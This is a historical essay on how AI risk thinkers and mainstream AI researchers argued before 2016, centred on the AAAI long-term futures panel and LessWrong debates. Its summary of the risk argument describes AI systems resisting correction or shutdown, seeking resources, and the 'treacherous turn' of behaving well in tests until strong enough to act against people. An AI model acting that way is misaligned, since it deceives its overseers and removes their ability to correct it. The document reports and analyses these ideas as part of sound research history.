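# Public exchanges between AI risk thinkers and AI researchers before 2016

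## The two groups and what divided them

Between 2000 and 2015, a small number of writers and philosophers argued in public that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Most scientists building AI at the time disagreed or had never heard the argument. The two groups wrote to and about each other on mailing lists and forums, and in emailed interviews, surveys, essays and newspapers. They also occasionally met on stage. These exchanges are evidence of how far apart the groups were, and of whether one side or both kept them apart.

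### Who they were

The people who gave the warning, here called AI risk thinkers, worked mainly at two small organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg (2024), a long-time member, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that AI became a main topic there only after 2010. The Oxford group also started a blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, grew out of that blog and was founded in 2009.

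According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), these two organisations did almost all the work on the safety of advanced AI in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. That count excludes research in ordinary computer science, such as work on verifying and controlling software, that might also have helped. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the Singularity Institute was too small to do the needed research alone, and asked for co-authors.

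Mainstream AI researchers, the scientists in universities and industry who worked on existing AI, numbered in the thousands. They published at large conferences on AI and machine learning, such as the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. The AI risk thinkers mostly published on their own websites, in philosophy journals and in edited books, so a researcher could follow the field's literature for years without coming across their work. When Yudkowsky (2006) looked for earlier work on AI as a global catastrophic risk, he found "no existing major works to cite". He was drafting "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that appeared in 2008 in a book Bostrom co-edited. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute,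 later told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem.

A smaller set of people fits in neither group. These researchers wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. Ben Goertzel organised much of this community. Marcus Hutter devised its best-known theory, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer can run. Like the AI risk thinkers, AGI researchers believed that human-level machines were a serious prospect, and the two circles overlapped. Yudkowsky thanked Goertzel for comments on his 2006 draft. Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI in January 2011. Tallinn recalled that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, told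 the same conference that AI developers ought to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

People in the two groups who were in contact did not always agree. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) accepted that AGI carried risks, possibly to human existence, but rejected the stronger claim that an advanced AGI without provably safe goals would probably end in disaster. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the stronger claim.

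### The argument in four steps

Several authors developed the reasoning that Goertzel had to piece together for himself. Their work spanned about sixty years and began within computing. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, collected the early statements on LessWrong under his forum name, lukeprog. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that machines would at some stage "take control". The version that the AI risk thinkers defended has four steps.

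The risk thinkers' argument starts from the claim that machines can reach human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky's chapter supports this with physics. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. A brain-like machine could therefore in principle run a million times faster than a brain and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. This argument doesn't establish when such a machine might be built. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to build one and that it might not come for decades. They asked only that people not rule out an earlier arrival, given the stakes.

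The next issue is speed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. (Later writers use "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.) Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reprints a passage in which Good says the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

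Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If *k* is 0.9994, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − *k*), or roughly 1,700, and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the expected number grows without limit. The two values differ by about a tenth of one per cent, so steady progress by human researchers could carry a system over the threshold with little warning. The comparison shows how a sudden jump could happen, but not that *k* would exceed one for AI, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that returns could diminish once the easy improvements were gone. They still expected a high rate of improvement, partly because there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of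 the first capable program.

A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that takes hours, days or weeks. Critics often took this speed to be the central issue. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought very fast growth was likely, but added that his argument would still hold if the growth took two years.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more intelligent machines need not be morally better. If they were, speed would matter less. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. This could be true even if moral truths exist, because a machine could plan superbly and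 still lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp them and act on them. The thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely it is. The argument for danger depends on Bostrom's further claim that simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

The last step is that a capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic statement of this at the first AGI conference, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007). He argued that a system with almost any goal will do better if it improves itself and gains resources, and worse, by the measure of its present goal, if someone changes that goal or destroys the machine. Such a system would therefore tend to protect itself and its goal, even without malice or fear of death. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as present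 "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for a designer to counteract them. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word, pointing out that most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would call that a drive.

In 1970, Good had already responded to the objection that people could simply switch the machine off. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprinted, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the point its best-known form, the "treacherous turn". A weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is out of the test environment and strong enough to stop. The system need not have planned any deception from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does so by being helpful and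 earning money, until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

If correction may fail later, the goals have to be right beforehand. Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people, even while it rewrites itself. He and his colleagues argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, and that a machine with good goals should likewise refuse to alter them. The same reasoning lay behind the fear that a machine with bad goals would resist correction. Safety research therefore had to come before the machine, which was awkward for working scientists because it meant changing course right away.

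### Why most researchers found it remote

AI had a history of promises like Good's. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name, predicted in their proposal that ten men could make a "significant advance" in two months on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The field lost funding when results disappointed. The British government cut its support after a harsh review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and funding fell again in the late 1980s after the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. Researchers who had lived through these "AI winters" learned to be modest in what they promised.

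In his chapter, Yudkowsky also described a taboo in the field on talking about human-level machines, and a stronger one on claiming any ability that running code had not yet shown. He suggested that anyone who said they worked on Friendly AI seemed to colleagues to be boasting that their own program was powerful enough to need it. He was speculating from personal conversations, but this explanation is more sympathetic to researchers than calling them complacent. But he called one reply he often heard, that nobody need worry about Friendly AI because nobody yet had AI, "misguided or downright suicidal".

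The systems researchers worked with gave little support to the fear either. A chess program could only play chess, and a speech recogniser often transcribed badly because it had too little intelligence. Bostrom granted that such experience would teach people that smarter AI is safer, but argued that this would stop being true once AI became smart enough. Engineers count good behaviour in testing as evidence of safety. Someone who accepts the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to act against people, cannot give that evidence much weight. Neither side could point to an experiment that would settle the matter.

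The AI risk thinkers also offered little that researchers could use. Yudkowsky held that neural networks were too opaque and evolutionary methods too loose to serve as a basis for Friendly AI. He was in effect telling specialists that their best tools were the wrong ones. As late as 2014, MIRI's technical programme put little emphasis on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and was then becoming the field's dominant method. The AI risk thinkers' case was also hard to find in finished form. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. After reading the draft, Muehlhauser told him that his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing".

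Some mainstream researchers took an interest in AI risk. The 2003 edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had a section on the ethics and risks of AI that mentioned Good's intelligence explosion. In 2006, Yudkowsky cited the textbook as very much the exception.

### The main exchanges, 2001 to 2015

- **2001:** Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sets out a design for benevolent machines. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposes another, in which machines learn to value human happiness.
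- **June 2006:** Hibbard and Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argue by email, with copies to several mailing lists, one of them for AGI researchers.
- **March 2008:** Omohundro presents his paper at the first AGI conference, in Memphis.
- **Late 2008:** The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debate online how suddenly AI could improve itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky meet again for a live debate in 2011.
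- **2008–2009:** The AAAI convenes a panel on the long-term future of AI, whose members are on the whole sceptical of an intelligence explosion.
- **2010:** Goertzel publishes his criticism of the Singularity Institute.
- **2011–2013:** Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, emails questions about risk to AI researchers.
- **2012–2013:** Vincent Müller and Bostrom survey researchers on when human-level AI will arrive and how it will turn out.
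- **September 2013:** Russell gives the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that the Future of Humanity Institute hosts in Oxford.
- **July 2014:** *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain, and in September in the United States, as Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported.
- **2014–2015:** Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng and other prominent AI researchers answer the warnings in essays and in the press.
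- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brings people from both groups together in Puerto Rico.

### How to tell whether the groups were far apart

Claims about this kind of distance are hard to check, so it helps to look for recorded evidence. The names on a panel or conference programme, and the names missing from it, are evidence of who was invited. Goertzel's claim to have skimmed all of Yudkowsky's writing is evidence of who had read whom, as is an essay that rebuts a book without quoting it.

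A reply can also miss the argument it answers. Saying that machines will have no lust for power does not answer Omohundro's argument, which does not assume that they will. Likewise, an AI risk thinker who repeats how bad a machine would be does not answer a doubt about whether it will ever exist. Another sign is who approached the other side, by writing to strangers or submitting work to its conferences. The Future of Humanity Institute described its appearances at the big machine learning conferences in 2016 as part of a strategy of "deeper integration" with that community, which suggests that integration had been limited before then. The last of the five signs, a change in someone's views or practice, is the most telling and the rarest in the record.

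Each type of document shows something different about the two groups. An official report contains the wording a selected group could agree on and tends to leave out what its members disagreed about. In forum threads, people wrote unguardedly to their own side, but the most frequent posters may have represented few others. Researchers interviewed by email answered in their own words, though someone else chose the questions, and the interviews don't include the views of those who never replied. Only surveys can show how common an opinion was, and their results depend on who responded and how the questions were asked. Essays are the best evidence of whether an author understood the opposing case, since the author had time to get it right. A press quotation is weak evidence of that, because a reporter picked one sentence out of a conversation, but it does show what the public heard. Recollections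 can include motives and private meetings that no document of the time records. However, the people recalling them knew by then how AI had developed, and may have adjusted their memory of what they once believed.

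## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The nearest thing to an official reply from mainstream AI researchers in these years came from the AAAI. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a study of how AI might change society in the long run. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the study, which was called the AAAI's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Horvitz told John Markoff of The New York Times that he had commissioned it because people worried about intelligent machines were growing louder and "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009).

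AAAI still publishes the panel's terms of reference, which include the question that concerned the AI risk thinkers. Members were to review the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control". The terms cite I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, on the "singularity", his name for the point at which machines smarter than people bring such rapid change that the human era ends. They also mention films about machines out of control and Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must obey built-in laws. The panel was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", and to consider guidelines for research and limits on the behaviour of autonomous systems.

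The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the one on the pace of progress, public concerns and human control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led the one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, members met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Those dates come from AAAI's caption to the group photograph, which names 19 of the 25 members, but Markoff gave the date as 25 February.

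In July, Horvitz, Selman and six other members gave a one-hour briefing in Pasadena at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's largest meetings. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), does not list McAllester among the speakers, although his subgroup had handled the question of control. In August, Horvitz and Selman summarised the findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a document of a few pages that they called an interim report.

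No final report seems to have followed, though Markoff had told his readers to expect a report by the end of 2009. In 2012 Springer reprinted the summary in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the abstract of Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012) still included the sentence about a final report that "has not yet been issued". As of 2026, AAAI's page on the study had the interim report and the slides from Pasadena but no later document. Almost everything known about the panel's collective opinion therefore comes from the chairs' few pages.

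### Who sat on the panel

Horvitz and Selman reasonably described the members as leading AI researchers. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Sebastian Thrun, who later developed Google's driverless car. Two other members, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, became well-known critics of the AI risk thinkers, Ng for comparing their worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and Etzioni for an essay against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

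No member came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and Horvitz did not appoint Ben Goertzel or anyone else who organised the AGI researchers. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody had been at Asilomar from the machine ethics community, which studies how to make machines behave morally. They had a stake in the complaint, because they had just published an academic book on the subject. But their remark makes it less likely that Horvitz singled out the AI risk thinkers for exclusion. He seems to have invited almost only eminent scientists from his own field, so nobody at Asilomar had made a career of arguing that AI could become uncontrollable.

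The AGI researchers' 2009 conference, AGI-09, also held a workshop on what would happen if they succeeded. According to the *Conference Schedule*, Robin Hanson spoke on the economics of AI, Goertzel on a safe singularity, and Selmer Bringsjord under the title "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". There was also a panel on the possibility of a hard takeoff. None of the three speakers sat on the AAAI panel.

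It is harder to establish whether Horvitz's panel consulted an AI risk organisation less formally. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the participants "reviewed prior writings" on the intelligence explosion, but did not list them. The members could have read Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk, both in print by 2008. The panel published nothing that mentions either work or any contact with Omohundro or Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that he did not expect senior researchers to take any notice of him.

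A few years later, AI researchers invited a risk thinker to speak with them. At IJCAI in 2013, Stuart Russell chaired a session on what would happen if AI succeeded. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke alongside Thrun and Henry Kautz, AAAI's president from 2010 to 2012. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013), who also spoke, recalled about 45 minutes of discussion that was "intense but cordial".

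### What the chairs reported

The passage on long-term danger comes under the heading of McAllester's subgroup. Horvitz and Selman described the subject as a set of concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised by science fiction. They divided popular expectations into utopia and catastrophe. They named Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, as an example of the utopian view. They named nobody who expected catastrophe, and cited only "popular novels and movies" about people losing control of robots. They wrote that the panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors".

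Good and Vinge both appear in the panel's terms of reference. The interim report uses Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" but doesn't name him, Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. Someone who read only the report would not learn that any scientist or philosopher had argued for the catastrophic view.

Kurzweil and the films do not represent the AI risk thinkers' views well. Kurzweil expected AI to share human values because he thought it would become part of human bodies and brains. The AI risk thinkers held that AI would lack good values unless someone deliberately built them in. Robots in films usually rebel out of something like hatred or ambition, but Omohundro's argument about AI drives does not depend on any such motive. Someone could therefore reject both Kurzweil's hopes and the plot of *The Terminator* without having considered Omohundro's argument.

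The chairs described Good's idea fairly. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". So the panel considered both the speed of AI progress and the loss of control. The interim report does not discuss why a very capable machine might have the wrong goals or why it would resist correction, which are the steps that connect the two in the AI risk thinkers' case.

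It also gives few reasons for the scepticism it records. The closest it comes is a later passage in which Horvitz and Selman explained the choice of Asilomar. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the newly discovered ability to splice genetic material from different organisms. They had recently halted some of their own experiments and urgently needed rules. According to the chairs, AI was in a different position. Its progress had been "relatively graceful", and AI scientists openly called the pace disappointing.

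Decades of graceful progress were a fair reason to doubt that disaster was close in 2009, but a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion. If Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor was right, that progress would look the same whether or not an explosion lay ahead. The panel may have had good answers to him, but nobody outside it could examine them.

Horvitz and Selman also reported that the members saw value in research on ways of "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a program means proving, or checking systematically, that it cannot do certain things. Engineers already did this for some conventional software, and the panel wanted it for AI to "minimize unexpected outcomes". An AI risk thinker could have agreed with all of this, though the chairs did not present verification as a defence against superintelligence.

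Some members went further and recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. The chairs wrote that such technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. Hanson and Yudkowsky had attempted something similar in their online debate of late 2008. The chairs did not say which members made the recommendation or how many there were.

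McAllester's subgroup nevertheless suggested that scientists tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and direct attention towards shorter-term problems that people could act on. This advice is hard to square with the request for better definitions. Scientists can be confident that a vaguely defined event is unlikely, especially if the only question is whether it will happen soon. But reassuring the public on those grounds requires an explanation, and the interim report recommends sharing the rationale without providing it.

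The other two subgroups discussed more specific topics, including machine learning that protects privacy, the transfer of control between a person and a machine partway through a task, and systems able to explain their own reasoning. They considered who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people might react to robots that imitate emotions. They also gave advice about crime. Horvitz and Selman imagined malware that would study its victims for a long time before acting. They knew of no such attack but called for research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

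The panel was therefore willing to prepare for a harm that nobody had yet observed, but for the loss of control it recommended only general work on verification. One likely reason is that computer viruses already existed and the members knew how to make them cleverer, whereas nobody could trace a similar path from the programs of 2009 to a superintelligence. Horvitz and Selman did not address the reply an AI risk thinker would have made, that the absence of a visible path was weak evidence because AI researchers had so often been wrong about the timing of advances.

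### Early criticism

Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's opponent in the emails of 2006, objected to the advice about reassuring the public. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped the panel with Kurzweil as people trying to soothe fears that deserved attention. He thought machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He reasoned that human minds have a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible.

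But Hibbard feared what the machines' owners would do with them, and did not defend the claim that the panel had rejected. "We may not have to fear humans losing control of machines", he wrote. His examples of harm were mass unemployment, invasion of privacy, unstable financial markets and robot armies serving dictators. He also expected that rich people would buy greater intelligence and use it to become richer, until nobody else could catch up. Several of these worries resemble those of the panel's other subgroups. He differed from the panel mostly in how powerful he expected the technology to become and in wanting a public debate, whereas McAllester's subgroup had recommended education.

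Springer reprinted the interim report in a book with two short replies. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, read the panel's scepticism as a sign of disappointment. In his view, AI researchers had promised human-level machines for fifty years without producing them, and without a breakthrough they had settled for a narrow idea of AI. Arel thought a breakthrough could come fairly soon, perhaps from neuroscience research, and cited deep learning as one early product of that work. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would have to influence it. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

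Vinge, who had popularised the singularity, gave a friendlier reply. He agreed with the panel about the value of better collaboration between people and machines, and called this, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome. He did not complain about the panel's scepticism. He thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the effort over time, "mostly for happy reasons". Horvitz and Selman had mentioned futurists and science fiction authors as holders of radical views, but Vinge, a prominent example, was not especially alarmed.

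### The panel in the press

Most people who heard of the panel heard of it from Markoff. His story ran in late July 2009, a few weeks before the interim report, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". A photograph of a robot plugging itself into a wall socket was captioned "Servant now, master later?" The story began by reporting that computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Two days later, *New Scientist* published a story that AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists as "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

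The rest of Markoff's story was closer to the chairs' version. The scientists agreed that they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. They worried about criminals using AI, the loss of jobs, and robots able to kill without a human decision. The body of the story supports the part of the headline about scientists worrying, but gives little support to the part about machines outsmarting people.

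Markoff and the chairs did differ on one matter of substance. Horvitz and Selman wrote nothing about limiting research. Markoff reported that the panel was looking for ways to guide it, such as doing some of it in a high-security laboratory, an example that apparently came from Horvitz. He also emphasised the parallel with the biologists of 1975, which he said the organisers had deliberately evoked. In August, the chairs acknowledged the parallel but insisted that "the symbolism stops there", and that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a meeting. They may have been correcting the impression left by Markoff's story, although they did not mention the story.

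In the same interview, Horvitz compared the enthusiasm for superintelligent machines to religion. "Technologists are replacing religion", he told Markoff, with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that God will one day take the faithful up to heaven. The comparison was aimed at hopes like Kurzweil's, and it attributed the belief to the needs of the people who hold it. But Horvitz knew that the idea had a more respectable origin. In a comment on the 2009 blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, Markoff wrote that he had learned the history of the singularity from interviewing Horvitz. Markoff's account of that history begins with Good.

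Markoff also spoke to Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who had organised the biologists' meeting in 1975. Berg advised scientists to talk to the public early. Once the sides were entrenched, he said, as had happened with genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other".

### What individual members believed

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's two chairs, wrote in their summary what they thought they could publish in the name of 25 people, so it does not show what any one of them believed. They reported no vote, and their usual terms were "overall", "some panelists" and "a shared sense". Six members, including Etzioni and Grosz, do not appear in the Asilomar photograph, so they may have contributed only by email and phone. The membership list does not show that in 2009 Etzioni already held the opinions he published in 2014, or that Ng, who did go to Asilomar, agreed with the passage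 on loss of control.

McAllester's views are the clearest reason not to read the report that way. Shortly after Markoff's story appeared, McAllester discussed the singularity with Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist. Fortnow (2009) reports in *The Singularity* that McAllester would not commit to a date, but said it could come within a couple of decades and would "definitely happen eventually". McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that later there would be an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats.

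This is Good's intelligence explosion under another name. McAllester led the subgroup that advised telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, yet he believed that one of those outcomes was certain, and possibly near. He could still have been comfortable if he expected the chain reaction to turn out well, but Fortnow did not report his views on the danger. Even so, "overall skepticism" described the majority at most, and it concealed a disagreement among the study's leaders.

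Fortnow, at the other extreme, thought Markoff's article read a bit like bad science fiction. He did not believe there would ever be a singularity, because he thought people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that no computer can match. One reader compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Several others asked what a person could do that a computer could not. Fortnow and McAllester knew each other and worked in neighbouring parts of computer science, but McAllester's views on this were closer to Yudkowsky's than to Fortnow's.

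Mitchell told Markoff that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had gone to Asilomar "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and believing that the predictions of Kurzweil and of Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned about future technologies, were far off. He now wanted to be more outspoken, above all about the huge amounts of data that others collected on people's private lives. His remarks suggest that the meeting made him more concerned about the effects of AI, but it is unclear from them whether he had become any more worried about superintelligence.

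### How the panel's leaders described it later

About five years after Asilomar, Selman looked back on the study in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that the Future of Life Institute put on its website. He recalled a general feeling that developments in AI "required careful study but no high urgency for immediate action". He added that the warnings had come from outside the field and that members had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped.

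By Selman's account, the members had considered who was giving the warnings as well as the warnings themselves, which is hard to see in the interim report. That is not necessarily a fault, since people with no time to check an argument often rely on the competence of whoever makes it, and most of the AI risk thinkers had never built an AI system. It would also help explain why the chairs attributed the catastrophic view to novels and films. However, Selman was recalling the mood after his own had changed, and his phrase "careful study" is milder than the scepticism he and Horvitz recorded in 2009.

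By the time of the slides, sentiment had shifted "among a good fraction of AI researchers". Selman thought this was mainly because machine perception had begun to work. For half a century, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that something would supply the machine with a description of its surroundings, but nothing could do so reliably. Selman said that even Stanley, the robot car from Thrun's team that crossed a desert in 2005, had driven around "blind". Once computers could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect perception to the older methods, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

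He gave several other causes. Deep learning used ideas from the mid-1980s that had needed far more computing power and data to succeed. Researchers had not predicted this, and many had abandoned neural networks by the time it happened. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also deploying engineering teams on a scale new to AI. Selman still saw large gaps. He borrowed an example from Etzioni, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Programs of the time had no dependable way to tell that the table, not the ball, was made of Styrofoam, which a person knows at once.

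By Selman's account, researchers became more concerned because their own machines improved. He did not list any argument by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro among the reasons. If he was right, the panel's scepticism in 2009 was a judgement about feasibility, which new evidence could overturn. Progress in perception bears on whether human-level AI is coming but has little to do with whether such a machine would have dangerous goals, so researchers who changed their minds about feasibility still had to consider the question of goals.

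The slides do contain a trace of the AI risk thinkers' work. Selman proposed safeguards to keep AI systems within acceptable limits, either provable constraints on behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Above these proposals he wrote "Friendly AI by design", followed by Russell's name in brackets, although "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. Russell had come to advocate designing AI with human values in mind. The idea seems to have reached Selman through Russell, a colleague and textbook author, or at least Selman seems to have thought Russell the better name to give an audience.

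In early 2014 Horvitz proposed to Stanford University a programme that would study the effects of AI for a century and publish a new report every five years. Stanford accepted in June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the programme's roots to the AAAI panel and set out 18 topics for it to study. He had made the proposal before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July, so the study did not begin as a response to the book.

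One of the 18 topics was "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz described the fear that superintelligences might not act as humans wished and would threaten humanity. He distinguished a slow, insidious route to that point from a fast one. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. In 2009, he and Selman had reported that only some members wanted such research, but now it was on the agenda of a permanent institution. Horvitz also acknowledged that scientists, and not only science fiction writers, had raised the possibility, though he still didn't name any of the scientists.

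Much of Horvitz's attitude had stayed the same. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", he wrote in the memo, and studies might help by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. He also asked whether anxiety about losing control could slow or stop important research. He expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced. But he added that studies could also reduce anxiety by offering guidance on making the outcomes less likely, which allowed for the possibility that their likelihood was not already low. McAllester's subgroup had wanted to tell the public that it was low.

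Four of the seven members of the committee that ran the new study had been on the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Mitchell, Alan Mackworth and Grosz, the committee's chair. Grosz reviewed the old panel's findings in her slides for IJCAI in 2015, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The interim report had described "overall skepticism" about the loss of control, but she listed "differences of opinion within AI community". She may have been describing the field of 2015 as much as the panel of 2009, although McAllester's remarks suggest that her wording would also have suited the panel. She also set her audience group exercises. One group was to think of a costly or catastrophic outcome of AI systems already in use, and of ways for the field to make it less likely.

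## What AI risk thinkers said about AI researchers on their own forums

In November 2009, about three months after Horvitz and Selman released the AAAI panel's interim report, Robin Hanson raised it on LessWrong in the thread *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009). Members posted questions there for Yudkowsky and voted for the ones they most wanted him to answer on video. The thread drew 701 comments. Yudkowsky filmed his answers a month after the thread opened, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Video Answers*, but he and Hanson also argued at length in the comments about why distinguished AI researchers disagreed with him.

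Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, had written for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky. He expected machines to transform the economy but doubted that a single project could take over the world.

### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson asked why most academic experts in AI and long-term economic growth, the fields that overlapped with Yudkowsky's, did not accept Yudkowsky's main claims after considering his main arguments. He was relying on informal conversations with people in both fields. Michael Vassar, then the Singularity Institute's president, denied that most experts disagreed with Yudkowsky. He wrote that most people agreed once someone had worked the claims out clearly. He thought that those who sided with Hanson were mostly attracted to libertarianism, and that a single controlling system sounded too evil for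 them to accept.

Yudkowsky asked who, besides Hanson, had considered his arguments. Hanson declined to name people based on private conversations, and pointed out that Yudkowsky could define understanding strictly enough to exclude as many of them as he liked. Yudkowsky agreed that his standard was high. He said he knew of no academics who had even tried to consider the arguments, other than Hanson and those in Bostrom's circle, and that as far as he knew, Bostrom did not particularly disagree with him.

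Hanson then wrote that surely some members of the AAAI panel had considered Yudkowsky's arguments to some degree. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't "particularly looked at that". He thought others at the Singularity Institute had, and expected they would have told him about any analysis that was serious or new "by our standards". He said he felt very little need to explain why people who had not read his arguments might disagree with him.

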